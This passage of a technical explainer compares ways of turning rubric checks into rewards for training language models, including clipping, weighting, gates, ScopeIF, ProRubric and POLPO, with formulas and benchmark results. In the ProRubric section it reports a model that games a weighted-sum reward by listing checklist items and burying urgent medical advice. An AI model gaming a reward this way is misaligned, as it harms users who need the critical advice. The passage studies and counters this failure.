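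| Clipping | 77.22% | 16.11% | 85.37% | 42.12% |

RLVR² keeps only the order of the answers on each condition, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the resulting wins, ties and losses, and averages the fitted strengths.

Clipping comes first in every column, but some margins are tiny. For Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric, it beats the average probability by one group. Over all four settings, it ranks 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 961 for the plain average. A better judge makes a much bigger difference. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raises the plain average's accuracy by 10 points on PointRubric and 22 on RubricHub-6.

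The corrections mostly occur where the decomposition predicts. Among the pairs with a defined gain term, clipping corrected 74 that the plain average had ranked incorrectly, and the gain term hurt in 58 of those. Clipping also introduced errors in 35 pairs that the plain average had ranked correctly.

The upper limit accounts for most of the improvement. Using it alone ranked 1,004 groups correctly, three fewer than using both limits. The lower limit matters in cases such as one PointRubric group, where one answer met three of six conditions and another met only one. On a condition that neither met, Qwen3.6-27B scored the better answer −6.25 and the worse one −4.125. With only an upper limit, that gap put the worse answer ahead. A lower limit of −3.75 gave both the same score on that condition, which put the better answer ahead again.

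Fan and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 conditions, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, a writing test scored from 10 to 100, the model's score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the plain average as its reward, 48.5 with the average probability and 52.2 with clipping. Each trained result is an average over three runs, which varied by less than half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. But the comparison leaves out the yes-or-no count, a common reward in practice, and WritingBench measures general writing quality, not the number of conditions met.

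### Other rules on the same answers

The next table applies several rules to the autumn answers. The weighted average gives the sentence count twice the weight of the other conditions, and the gate treats avoiding "green" as essential. ScopeIF, a training method, uses the size of each violation instead of the judge's confidence. Its row is based on D having two sentences, using "green" once and ending with a statement.

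| Rule | C (3 met) | A (2 met) | B (1 met) | D (0 met) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.00 | −0.67 | 0.67 | −2.00 |
| Clipping | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Yes-or-no count, as a share | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Average probability | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Weighted average | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| Gate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ScopeIF | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

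If one answer scores at least as high as another on every condition, none of these rules can rank it lower. The rules differ in how they trade off one condition against another and in how many ties they create.

**Yes-or-no counts** turn each score into 1 if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. This removes every difference in confidence and reproduces the exact count order if all the verdicts are right. But a wrong verdict can create a tie, as it does between C and A if the judge scores C at −1.4 or −0.5 for avoiding "green". Ties largely explain the low figures for counts in the earlier table, because a group fails that test if any two answers that should rank differently are tied.

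Converting the scores to probabilities keeps them between 0 and 1 while still letting them vary with confidence. In the example, this shrinks B's lead to about 0.01 but doesn't remove it. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, 94% were above 0.98 or below 0.02, so averaging them was much like counting positive verdicts, with small differences to break ties. When the better answer received fewer positive verdicts than the worse one, averaging probabilities corrected the order in at most 15% of pairs, while clipping corrected 19% to 36%. Fan and colleagues also divided the scores by constants from 0.25 to 32 before converting them, which changes how quickly the probabilities approach 0 or 1, but no constant did better than clipping.

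### Weights

A weight multiplies the gain, so condition $k$ influences the reward by $w_k\Delta_k$, not $w_k$. A user who gives the sentence count twice the weight of the other conditions should prefer A to B by 3 to 1, but the weighted average of the judge's scores still ranks B higher. It ranks A higher only if the weight of the sentence count exceeds 3.

Fan and colleagues checked this on PointRubric's test split, whose official weights are 3 for hard conditions and 1 for soft ones. They also used these weights to define the correct order. Even so, compared with equal weights, applying the official weights to the judge's scores lowered the share of fully correct groups in four of ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. Learned weights raised it in nine of the ten, but a developer needs labelled answers to learn them.

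Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set weights without labels by measuring how widely a judge's ratings on each condition are spread. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings covered the scale, the less often the rule favoured the answer that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on the two datasets. Their weight for rule k is

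$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/2}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/2}}$$

where $H_k$ is the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. On the safety questions in the original RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, this reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a trained network. With a different base model it reached 83.1%, while equal weights reached 77.7%.

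Entropy is a poor guide for ranking partly correct answers because it depends on how often each score occurs, not on how far apart the scores are. In the autumn example, every condition has two equally common scores, so all three get the same weight and B still beats A. With yes-or-no scores, a condition that 95% of answers meet has lower entropy than one that half meet, so the formula would give the first 28% more weight, although it separates far fewer answers. Li and colleagues tested agreement with human preferences about safety, where a rule with widely spread ratings may well be unreliable. Their results don't show that the weights preserve an order based on conditions met.

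Negative weights can create ties among the lowest-scoring answers. The standard formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises any total below 0 to 0. Suppose two requirements have weight 1 each and two faults have weight −2 each. An answer that meets one requirement and has one fault totals −0.5, and an answer that meets one requirement and has both faults totals −1.5. Both get 0, although the first is better. Removing the lower limit avoids this tie, and GRPO doesn't need positive rewards.

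### Gates on essential conditions

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, frontier models write a rubric for each question, mark each condition as essential or additional, and give each condition a weight from 1 to 3. A gate sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential condition or only partly satisfies two. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum of the condition scores.

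Before adding the scores, the method stretches them within each group. If the scores on a condition fall on both sides of a threshold, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If they differ but are all at or above the threshold, they are stretched to run from 0.5 to 1. If they differ but are all at or below it, they run from 0 to 0.5. This separates answers with similar scores, such as two transcriptions that both score above 0.9 even though one has one mistake and the other has ten.

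With the judge's probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, stretching turns every score in the autumn example into 0 or 1. A then beats B even without a gate. If avoiding "green" is essential, the gate also reduces B to zero, tying it with D. If the closing question is essential instead, A gets zero and B keeps 0.33, which is right for a user who needs the question.

Stretching the scores before applying the gate can give a good answer a reward of zero. Suppose every answer in a group comfortably passes two essential conditions, with scores from 0.91 to 0.99 on each. If an answer scores 0.98 on both conditions, stretching lowers both scores to 0.94. Both scores now count as only partial satisfaction, so the published equations give the answer a reward of zero. A developer could avoid this by applying the gate to the original scores, with a pass mark below 1, and using the stretched scores only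 in the sum.

The researchers trained a model to answer questions about images and compared their method with a reward that only checks the final answer. With their method, the average score on 15 benchmarks was 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 percentage points higher for the three sets of training data. They chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same benchmarks, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat inflated. The two rewards also differ in the rubric, the judging method and the stretching, so the gains can't be attributed to the gate alone.

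A gentler option is to let doubt about one condition reduce the credit for those that depend on it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* treats each judge score as evidence of the probability that a condition holds, adjusts that probability according to the condition's prerequisites, and sums the results. An uncertain verdict on a basic condition then lowers the credit for the extras without reducing the whole reward to zero.

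### Keeping partial credit below a full condition

Giving credit for near misses raises another problem, because the credit for several near misses can add up to more than the credit for one fully met condition. In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a reward that gives credit for near misses while preventing this. It covers conditions that a judge can check by measuring something, such as word count, a keyword or a format.

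The judge reports the measured value and the permitted range. Let d be the distance from the value to the nearest end of the range and s the size of the requirement. For a range with an upper limit, s is the midpoint of the range, counting from zero if there is no lower limit. For a minimum alone, s is that minimum, and s is never less than 1. The credit for the measurement is

$$g = e^{-3d/s}$$

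With a limit of 80 words, s is 40, so a notice of 82 words gets a credit of 0.86 and one of 300 words gets almost none. Oddly, the same 82-word notice gets a higher credit, 0.93, if the prompt asks for exactly 80 words, because s is then 80. When a condition covers several parts of an answer, such as every paragraph, its credit is the geometric mean over the parts.

If an answer meets m of n conditions, the reward is

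$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(m + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i \in F} g_i\right)$$

where F is the set of failed conditions and |F| is their number. If nothing failed, the second part is zero. Each failed condition has a credit below 1, so their average is below 1 as well, and the reward stays between m/n and (m + 1)/n without reaching the upper figure. An answer that meets more conditions therefore always gets a higher reward, and near misses only decide the order among answers that meet the same number.

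Answer A fails only the closing-question condition. A failed format condition counts as a measurement of 0 where 1 is required, so its credit is $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, and A gets (2 + 0.05)/3, or 0.68. Answer B has two sentences instead of three, which earns 0.37, and uses "green" once, which earns 0.05. Those two credits average 0.21, so B gets (1 + 0.21)/3, or 0.40.

Averaging the credits directly would also rank these two correctly, but it fails in other cases. Suppose one answer meets one of three conditions and misses the others by a wide margin, while another narrowly misses all three, earning a credit of 0.86 on each. A direct average gives them 0.33 and 0.86. ScopeIF gives them 0.33 and 0.29, so the answer that meets more conditions ranks higher, but by only 0.05. Wen and colleagues write that satisfying more conditions guarantees a "discrete reward leap", but the formula guarantees only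 the order, and the gap shrinks as the near misses get closer to meeting their conditions.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on about 17,000 instructions, changing only the reward. The table shows the average over twelve measures from four instruction-following tests, and the share of their own 1,000 test instructions on which the model met every condition.

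| Reward | 4B, average | 4B, all conditions met | 8B, average | 8B, all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6 | 5.2% | 42.2 | 7.2% |
| All-or-nothing | 47.3 | 10.5% | 49.4 | 14.2% |
| Share of conditions met | 50.0 | 12.8% | 53.3 | 17.7% |
| Direct average of credits | 51.6 | 14.1% | 53.5 | 16.0% |
| ScopeIF | 52.8 | 15.3% | 55.2 | 19.6% |

For the larger model, adding credit for near misses without the bound barely changed the average, and fewer answers met every condition than when the reward was simply the share of conditions met. Adding the bound improved both figures. This would be expected if near misses were competing with full compliance, but the evidence is limited. The table omits variation between training runs, and the same judge model supplied the training rewards and scored the researchers' own test. On IFHierBench, a public test with conditions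 on particular parts of an answer, the direct average beat ScopeIF on two of the four comparisons.

The bound also preserves only the order implied by the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. To make the verdicts more accurate, ScopeIF lets the judge write and run a short program that isolates the relevant part of an answer and counts what the condition asks for. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, this raised agreement with human labels on individual conditions from 92.3% to 93.5%, and on which of two answers met more conditions from 81.0% to 84.2%. The order that the formula preserves therefore still differed from the human labels in nearly one pair in six.

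## When partial credit helps or harms training

A reward can rank every partly correct answer correctly and still train a model badly. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of autumn in exactly two sentences, without the letter "e". The sentence count is easy and the letter rule is hard, so early in training a model may meet both conditions in 1% of its answers, only the sentence count in 60% and neither in 39%. A reward of 0.5 per condition ranks these three kinds of answer correctly. An all-or-nothing reward gives the last two the same score, but it can get the model to fully correct answers sooner.

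### How training stalls on the easier condition

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* explains this through policy gradient, the family of training methods that includes GRPO. In its simplest model, every possible answer y has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. Training changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{score}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

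where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and $\bar r$ is the model's average reward. A partly correct answer beats the average by less than a fully correct one does. But if the model writes it sixty times as often, its score can still grow faster. Probabilities add up to 1, so this growth can make the fully correct answer less likely, even though it earns the highest reward.

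The table shows the formula's results for a model that can write only one answer of each kind. The last two rows give the initial growth rate of the chance of a fully correct answer, as a fraction of its current value per unit of training time.

| | One easy and one hard condition | Two equally hard conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting both | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of meeting only one | 60% | 18% (9% for each) |
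| Chance of meeting neither | 39% | 81% |
| Growth with 0.5 per condition | −1.4% | +6.8% |
| Growth with all-or-nothing reward | +1.5% | +1.7% |

With one easy and one hard condition, the average reward under partial credit is 0.31. The partly correct answer's reward is 0.19 above that average, and the fully correct answer's is 0.69 above it. After multiplying these differences by the answers' probabilities, the partly correct answer's score grows more than 16 times as fast as the fully correct answer's. With two equally hard conditions, no partly correct answer is common enough to dominate, and partial credit speeds up early training.

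The researchers prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long. The chance of a fully correct answer keeps falling until the model writes almost nothing except the partly correct one. By then almost every answer earns about the average reward, so training has very little signal to learn from. If $p$ is the starting probability of the best answer, escaping takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ time. Giving the partly correct answer the lowest possible reward shortens the whole process to at most the order of $p^{-1}$. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but their ratio may grow slowly. Making $p$ a thousand times smaller raises the ratio of these bounds by only about 70%.

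The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and answers that share no features, so that learning one answer does not directly help the model learn another. Real answers share many features. The researchers show that when the best answer resembles the partly correct one, the model can be drawn to the partly correct answer and still make progress, but when their features are opposed, it may never reach the best answer. A model that has learned to write two sentences may well keep doing so while it learns to avoid the letter "e". Partial credit should be more dangerous when meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet.

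To test the idea on a language model, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They took general prompts and added two conditions that a program can check, such as starting the response with a verb. All prompts in a dataset had the same two conditions. One reward gave 0.5 for each condition met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one condition noticeably more often than the other, it learned only the easier one with partial credit but learned both with all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met them at similar rates, both rewards worked.

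The main comparison shows that stalling can happen, but it covers only two datasets, too few to show how often. The researchers also report cases in which one condition was much easier at the start and the model still learned both quickly with partial credit, even where all-or-nothing reward failed. In the ScopeIF experiments, too, rewarding the share of conditions met produced more fully correct answers than all-or-nothing reward. A gap between the starting rates is therefore a sign that training may stall, but it doesn't mean that it will.

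By the same theory, misranking an answer that scores below the language model's current average does little harm, because that answer generally loses probability anyway. The researchers built a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't penalize an error if every rejected answer scores below that average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model in place of human preferences. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer choosing between two reward models with similar accuracy may therefore have to run a short training trial with each.

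### When all-or-nothing reward teaches nothing

The case for partial credit is strongest when the model almost never writes a fully correct answer. Suppose GRPO samples two groups of eight descriptions of autumn, and each description must have two sentences and no letter "e". In the first group, five answers meet only the sentence condition and three meet neither. In the second, five meet only the sentence condition, two meet neither, and one meets both. The table gives the advantage for each kind of answer, with a dash where a group has none of that kind.

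| Conditions met | First group, all-or-nothing | First group, 0.5 per condition | Second group, all-or-nothing | Second group, 0.5 per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | – | – | +2.65 | +1.88 |
| Sentence count only | 0 | +0.77 | −0.38 | +0.21 |
| Neither | 0 | −1.29 | −0.38 | −1.46 |

With all-or-nothing reward, all eight answers in the first group score zero, so the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, it learns only about the sentence count, because no answer avoided the letter "e". If one of the three worst answers had avoided the letter but had the wrong number of sentences, partial credit would have reinforced that answer as well. In the second group, all-or-nothing reward discourages the answers that meet only the sentence count, while partial credit encourages them.

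If a model writes a fully correct answer 1% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one. That share rises to 34% at a 5% success rate and 57% at a 10% success rate. With 64 answers per group, even a 1% success rate yields a fully correct answer in 47% of groups, so a developer with enough computing power could enlarge the groups instead of changing the reward.

*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often groups of answers gave a learning signal before training. On IFM5, a set of prompts with one to five checkable conditions, all-or-nothing reward separated the answers in 17.7% of groups, while rewarding the share of conditions met did so in 47.7%. On MathIF, which combines mathematics problems with one to three such conditions, the figures were 26.4% and 75.5%.

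More training signal sometimes led to much better results. Qwen3-0.6B, with its reasoning mode on, was trained on problems like those in MathIF. It solved the problem and met every condition in 30.7% of cases when the reward was the share of conditions met, compared with 22.6% when the reward was all-or-nothing. On IFM5 the gap was much smaller, with 57.1% of answers meeting every condition under the first reward and 56.4% under the second. More groups to learn from evidently don't guarantee that the model learns the missing conditions.

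An artificial programming task shows both kinds of failure. In FizzBuzz, a program prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the input itself otherwise. Yamashita and colleagues had a small model fill in three pairs of divisor and output, and treated each input from 1 to 60 as a condition. They ran each setting five times with a budget of 512,000 programs. The table shows how many runs with the numbers 3 and 5 reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program.

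| Largest divisor the model could choose | Starting chance of a correct program | All-or-nothing | Share of conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 37,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 30 | 1 in 329,000 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

At the starting rates, the budget would yield about 14 correct programs in the smallest search, fewer than two in the next and most likely none in the largest. The results for all-or-nothing reward follow these numbers closely. Partial credit was more useful in the larger searches, but it could leave a rare case unsolved. With 3 and 11 as the two numbers, only the input 33 requires "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 programs, the models trained on the share of conditions met passed 98.07% of the inputs on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing 33, a failure that an average over conditions would hardly reveal.

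### When easy conditions make up for a critical one

Partial credit can also teach a model to meet easy conditions more often and a hard one less often. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on the mathematics task with its reasoning mode off. When they rewarded the share of conditions met, 76.0% of answers met every added condition, compared with 55.7% under all-or-nothing reward. But the model solved 27.1% of the problems, compared with 31.4% under all-or-nothing reward, and fully correct answers were no more common.

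*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a more serious trade-off in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a judge to check every condition in a rubric and a weighted sum as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were held out of training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

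| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same conditions, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same conditions, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
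| ProRubric, one group only | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Two judges that compared answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

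Even before training, the reward favored naming more checklist items over keeping the most important advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming one more checklist item, without discussing it, added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice subtracted only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed the score. Making both edits would therefore raise the score by about six points.

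As a remedy, the researchers propose *ProRubric*, which credits a group of conditions only when all of them hold. Each rubric has two to five groups, which cover tasks such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding where to send the patient. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if the answer does a specific harmful thing, such as delaying urgent care.

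Grouping conditions, so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them, shifts the incentive towards the condition the model meets least often. Suppose a model meets two easy conditions 90% of the time each and a hard one 20% of the time, independently. If the reward is an equally weighted sum of the three, raising any of these rates by one percentage point adds the same amount to the expected reward. If credit requires all three, raising the hard condition's rate by one point increases the chance of credit by 0.81 points (0.9 × 0.9), while raising an easy condition's rate by one point increases it by only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2).

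*ProRubric* raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and slightly improved coverage. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness rose more, from 29.5 to 45.8. Grouping the original conditions without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points for the smaller model, so most of that model's gain came from how the reward combines the conditions. Shorter answers and different weights barely helped.

It isn't clear that requiring every condition in a group is the best rule, since giving partial credit within groups did about as well, as did having the judge read the whole checklist and return one score. Under all these rewards, no condition earns a fixed amount on its own. Merging all the conditions into one group lowered coverage and brought back tied rewards. In about two-thirds of the sampled answer groups, every answer received the same reward.

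*ProRubric* reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Its appropriateness score is still 17 points below the untrained model's, and its answers are about three times as long, because extra material can earn credit in other groups. A language model scored both measures, so clinicians reading the same answers might judge the loss to be larger or smaller.

The effect also depends on the subject. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original conditions recovered at most 3.2 points, while *ProRubric*'s rewritten groups recovered 7.5. A developer can tell early in training whether a weighted sum will help or harm a task. In a second set of medical runs, it had already lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 of 300.

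### Training on dominance instead of a score

A sum has to rank answers that meet different conditions, so it lets one condition make up for another. Yamashita and colleagues avoid this with Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), which trains only on dominance relations.

They illustrate it with three programs and three tests. Program X passes tests 1 and 2, Y passes only test 3, and Z passes only test 1. X dominates Z, and no other program dominates another. An all-or-nothing reward would give no training signal here because no program passes all three tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give Y the same negative advantage as Z (−0.71), although Y is the only program that passes test 3. Repeated over many groups, such updates could remove the model's ability to pass test 3, which it still needs to write a fully correct program.

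POLPO first gives each answer y a score based on how much more likely the current model is to write it than the model was before training:

$$s(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed starting model and β sets the scale. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, uses the same score. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings, then turns the scores into a probability for every possible ranking. It fills the places from the top, choosing each answer with probability proportional to $e^{s}$ among those that remain. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings σ that respect the dominance relations and minimises

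$$\ell = -\log \sum_{\sigma \text{ respects dominance}} p(\sigma)$$

Three of the six possible rankings put X above Z. Their probabilities add up to $e^{s_X}/(e^{s_X}+e^{s_Z})$, which doesn't contain Y's score. Training therefore favours X over Z and affects Y's score only through the model's shared parameters. The calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments.

The method ignores many pairs, but it rarely ran short of data. Before training, 47.7% of groups on IFM5 contained at least one dominance pair, and the same share contained answers that met different numbers of conditions. On MathIF the figures were 75.2% and 75.5%. Groups whose answers differed without any dominance pair made up at most 1.3% of the samples taken before and after training. However, a group needs only one dominance pair to count, and most groups had eight or sixteen answers. Groups of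 two or three would supply a signal less often.

The table shows the percentage of test problems on which an answer passed every check. MBPP and APPS are sets of programming problems. The IFM5 results come from Qwen3-4B. A dash means the researchers report no result.

| Training method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS | IFM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 |
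| GRPO, all-or-nothing | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 |
| DPO on dominance pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 |
| POLPO, ranking by share passed | 42.0 | 67.4 | – | – |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 |

POLPO comes first in every column, and it reached the 90% mark in all five FizzBuzz runs at every search size. With 3 and 11 as the two numbers, it had a 99.28% chance of passing the input 33, compared with 0.03% for the share-based reward at the same point. FizzBuzz is the clearest evidence for the method because it has many conditions, one of which is easy to neglect.

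The evidence from ordinary code is weaker. The APPS result comes from a single training run and 1,000 test problems, and POLPO beat the best alternative, another policy-gradient method with all-or-nothing reward, by 16 problems. MBPP has only three tests per problem, so dominance and the share passed seldom lead to different comparisons. For Qwen3-4B, they could have done so in at most about 3% of groups. Yet POLPO's answers passed 75.5% of the tests on average, against 71.9% for the version that ranks by share. Either those few groups matter a great deal or some of the gap is due to chance, which is quite possible with three runs of each.

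For a prompt with two conditions, the two orders never disagree. In both, an answer that meets both conditions beats the rest, and an answer that meets one beats an answer that meets none. Neither order ranks the two kinds of half-correct answer against each other. Training on dominance therefore adds no new comparisons to the autumn task and may not prevent a stall. The IFM5 results partly fit this. POLPO's lead over GRPO rewarded by the share of conditions met is 2.0 points for prompts with one condition, 3.7 with two and 5.0 to 6.2 with three or more. Dominance can't directly explain the lead on prompts with one condition, so part of the gain probably comes from the DPO-style objective or carries over from prompts with more conditions.

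### Which pairs teach best

DPO on dominance pairs did almost as well as POLPO on IFM5, so a developer who already trains on preference pairs may gain more from choosing better pairs than from changing the training objective. Kim, Goyal and colleagues had earlier studied how to choose pairs in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* (2025). They defined 23 conditions that a program can check, such as ending with a one-sentence summary or using a set number of brackets, and generated 48,000 prompts with four, five or six conditions each. They scored each answer by the share of conditions it met and paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones.

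Training only on pairs with a large difference in score worked better than training only on pairs with a small difference, and a mixture of the two often worked best. The size of the difference mattered more than how correct the answers were. This supports learning from partly correct answers, since the better answer in a pair can be useful without being fully correct.

Part of the advantage of large score differences may come from dominance. Suppose a prompt has five conditions and every combination of met conditions is equally likely for a given score. An answer that meets four conditions then dominates an answer that meets one 80% of the time, but an answer that meets three dominates an answer that meets two only 30% of the time. In pairs with a small difference, the preferred answer therefore more often misses a condition that the rejected answer meets. Kim and colleagues selected pairs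 by score alone. Comparing dominance pairs with other pairs that have the same score difference would separate the effect of dominance from the effect of the score difference.

They also built pairs in which both answers start with the same text and then diverge. These pairs gave slightly but consistently better results than pairs of independently written answers, and the results varied less between training set-ups. Moderately hard prompts led to better results across the evaluation tasks, including the more complex ones. Very hard prompts yielded few usable pairs, and the models learned less from those pairs even when the number of pairs was the same. This agrees with the GRPO results, where models learned little from prompts that no answer came close to satisfying, whichever reward was used.

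### Choosing a reward and checking it

Before training, a developer can sample a few dozen answers to each of several hundred prompts and record how often the model meets each condition and how often it meets all of them. The developer can use these rates to make a reasonable first choice of reward. During training, the developer should plot each condition separately, because the average can rise while one condition stays at zero.

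| Choice | When to try it first | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing reward | Most groups already contain a fully correct answer | Most groups have tied rewards at zero, and fully correct answers don't become more common |
| Share of conditions met | Fully correct answers are rare, and the conditions are about equally hard | The average rises while the success rate on a hard condition stays flat or falls |
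| Groups of conditions that must hold together | Easy conditions could make up for a critical one | Many rewards are tied, or scores on criteria kept out of training fall |
| Training on dominance relations | Prompts have three or more conditions and no agreed weights | Few groups contain a dominance pair, or ranking by count does just as well |
| Larger groups or easier prompts | Few groups contain answers that differ | Groups still tie after the change, or progress doesn't carry over to the hard prompts |

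ScopeIF's credit for near misses can be added to the second option when most answers meet the same number of conditions, but training could still stall on an easy condition.

As a compromise, a developer can start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing reward later. This should work if the first phase makes fully correct answers more common. In a stall, however, partial credit makes them rarer, so a late switch could leave the model with fewer successes to learn from than it had at the start. The developer should switch as soon as enough groups contain a fully correct answer, and go back to an earlier checkpoint if the success rate on the hard condition has already begun to fall.
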